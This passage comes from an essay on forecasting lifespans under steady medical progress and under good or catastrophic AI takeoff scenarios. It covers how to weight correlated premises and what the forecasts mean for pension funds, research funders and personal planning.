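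Adding a category solves this. In the earlier example, suppose 0.2 of the 0.8 probability given to steady progress goes to a future like Amodei's, in which the 40-year-old has 80 years left. The average rises from 57 to 64 years. More usefully, the forecast now includes a one-in-five chance of living to 120, which someone choosing a pension would want to know.

AI already affects medicine, so no medical trend is free of it, but a conditional forecast has to exclude only the takeoff, not all AI. If AI-designed drugs start to pass phase 2 trials more often, the steady forecast should improve. AI's effect on death rates so far must be small, since no AI-discovered drug seems to be on the market yet. The boundary between steady progress and takeoff would become hard to maintain if AI kept speeding up medicine a little more each year. To prepare for that, a forecaster could set a threshold in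 advance, such as five times as many successful new treatments a year as in the 2010s.

Trials might also stay slow after a takeoff, as Miller argues they would for anti-ageing drugs. Suppose the treatments arrive 15 years after superintelligence. If the risk of dying rises with age as in the earlier examples, about 9 per cent of people who are 50 at the takeoff would die during the wait, compared with nearly half of those who are 70.

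This delay would lower Bostrom's break-even risk only from 97 to about 96 per cent, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 15, but it matters a great deal to a 70-year-old. Anyone estimating life after a good takeoff therefore needs the same evidence about trials that a medical forecaster uses. The objection is a good reason not to leave the takeoff forecast to AI experts alone, but it doesn't justify merging the two forecasts into one trend.

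### Multiplying the premises

One way to set the weight on the takeoff scenario is to multiply the probabilities of the six premises. If each is 0.7, the chance that all six hold is 0.7^6, or about 0.12.

People often estimate the probability of each premise without assuming that the earlier ones hold. Multiplying those estimates gives the wrong answer if the premises are correlated. Suppose technology is equally likely to be generally easier or generally harder to develop than experts think. Each premise has a 0.9 chance of holding in the easy case and a 0.5 chance in the hard case, so the average is still 0.7. The chance that all six hold is 0.53 in the easy case and 0.016 in the hard case, which averages 0.27, more than twice the 0.12 from multiplying 0.7 six times.

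The political forecaster Nate Silver multiplied in this way in August 2015. He listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, and noted that a 50 per cent chance of surviving each would give him about a 2 per cent chance overall. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove that 2 per cent was too low. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than expected, so the estimate of his chance of surviving the fourth should go up.

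The total probability of the fast scenario is also higher if superintelligence could arrive quickly even when one of the premises fails. If premises 1 to 3 each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that all three hold is 0.34. Adding an independent 20 per cent chance that Byrnes is right about a new learning algorithm raises the chance of reaching superintelligence quickly by either route to 0.47, and the total for the fast scenario from 0.12 to 0.16.

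A much longer life for the 40-year-old may not require all six premises, either. Cells can already make many kinds of medicine, so premise 5 may be unnecessary, and the other five together give a probability of 0.17. A catastrophe might need only premises 1 to 3, since an AI could kill people without inventing new medicines. The probability of a longer life still has to be multiplied by the chance that the AI's aims are harmless, and the probability of a catastrophe by the chance that they are harmful. Good and catastrophic takeoffs therefore need separate estimates, and someone who halves a single figure for "takeoff" may get both wrong.

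### Pensions, research and personal plans

If the 40-year-old in the original example retires at 67, a pension would last 18 years under steady progress, 173 years after a good takeoff and zero years after a catastrophe. The average is about 32 years. Ignoring interest, a fund that saved enough for 32 years of payments would have about three-quarters more than it needed under steady progress, the most likely case, but less than a fifth of what it needed after a good takeoff.

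Funds normally rely on averages because some members die early and others late. Averaging doesn't work for a takeoff, which would affect every member at once. A steeper blended trend would raise contributions without protecting the fund from either kind of takeoff. A fund would do better to set contributions by the steady forecast, including its ordinary high variant, and plan separately for a sudden rise in lifespans. It might, for example, reserve the right to raise the pension age.

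Research funders can look for projects that are useful in several scenarios. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* calls for more AI safety work that would be useful if human-level AI took 20 or 50 years, alongside work for the next ten. In medicine, tests that predict survival, long-term studies of ageing and more capacity for trials would help under steady progress and shorten the wait for treatments after a takeoff. Bostrom, replying to a reader, described progress in longevity medicine as a good way to make a slower approach to superintelligence worthwhile.

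Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one date. They want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under a different investment policy. They also want governments to agree in advance on what would make them revise their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. This approach suits contingency planning, but a funder dividing a fixed budget still needs at least rough probabilities.

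The 40-year-old should base most hard-to-reverse decisions on the steady forecast. In the example, someone who stops saving because they expect AI to soon bring either abundance or extinction has an 80 per cent chance of reaching retirement without enough money. The takeoff scenarios matter more for precautions that require little sacrifice. Not smoking and treating high blood pressure are worthwhile under steady progress, and also improve the chance of being alive when better treatments arrive.
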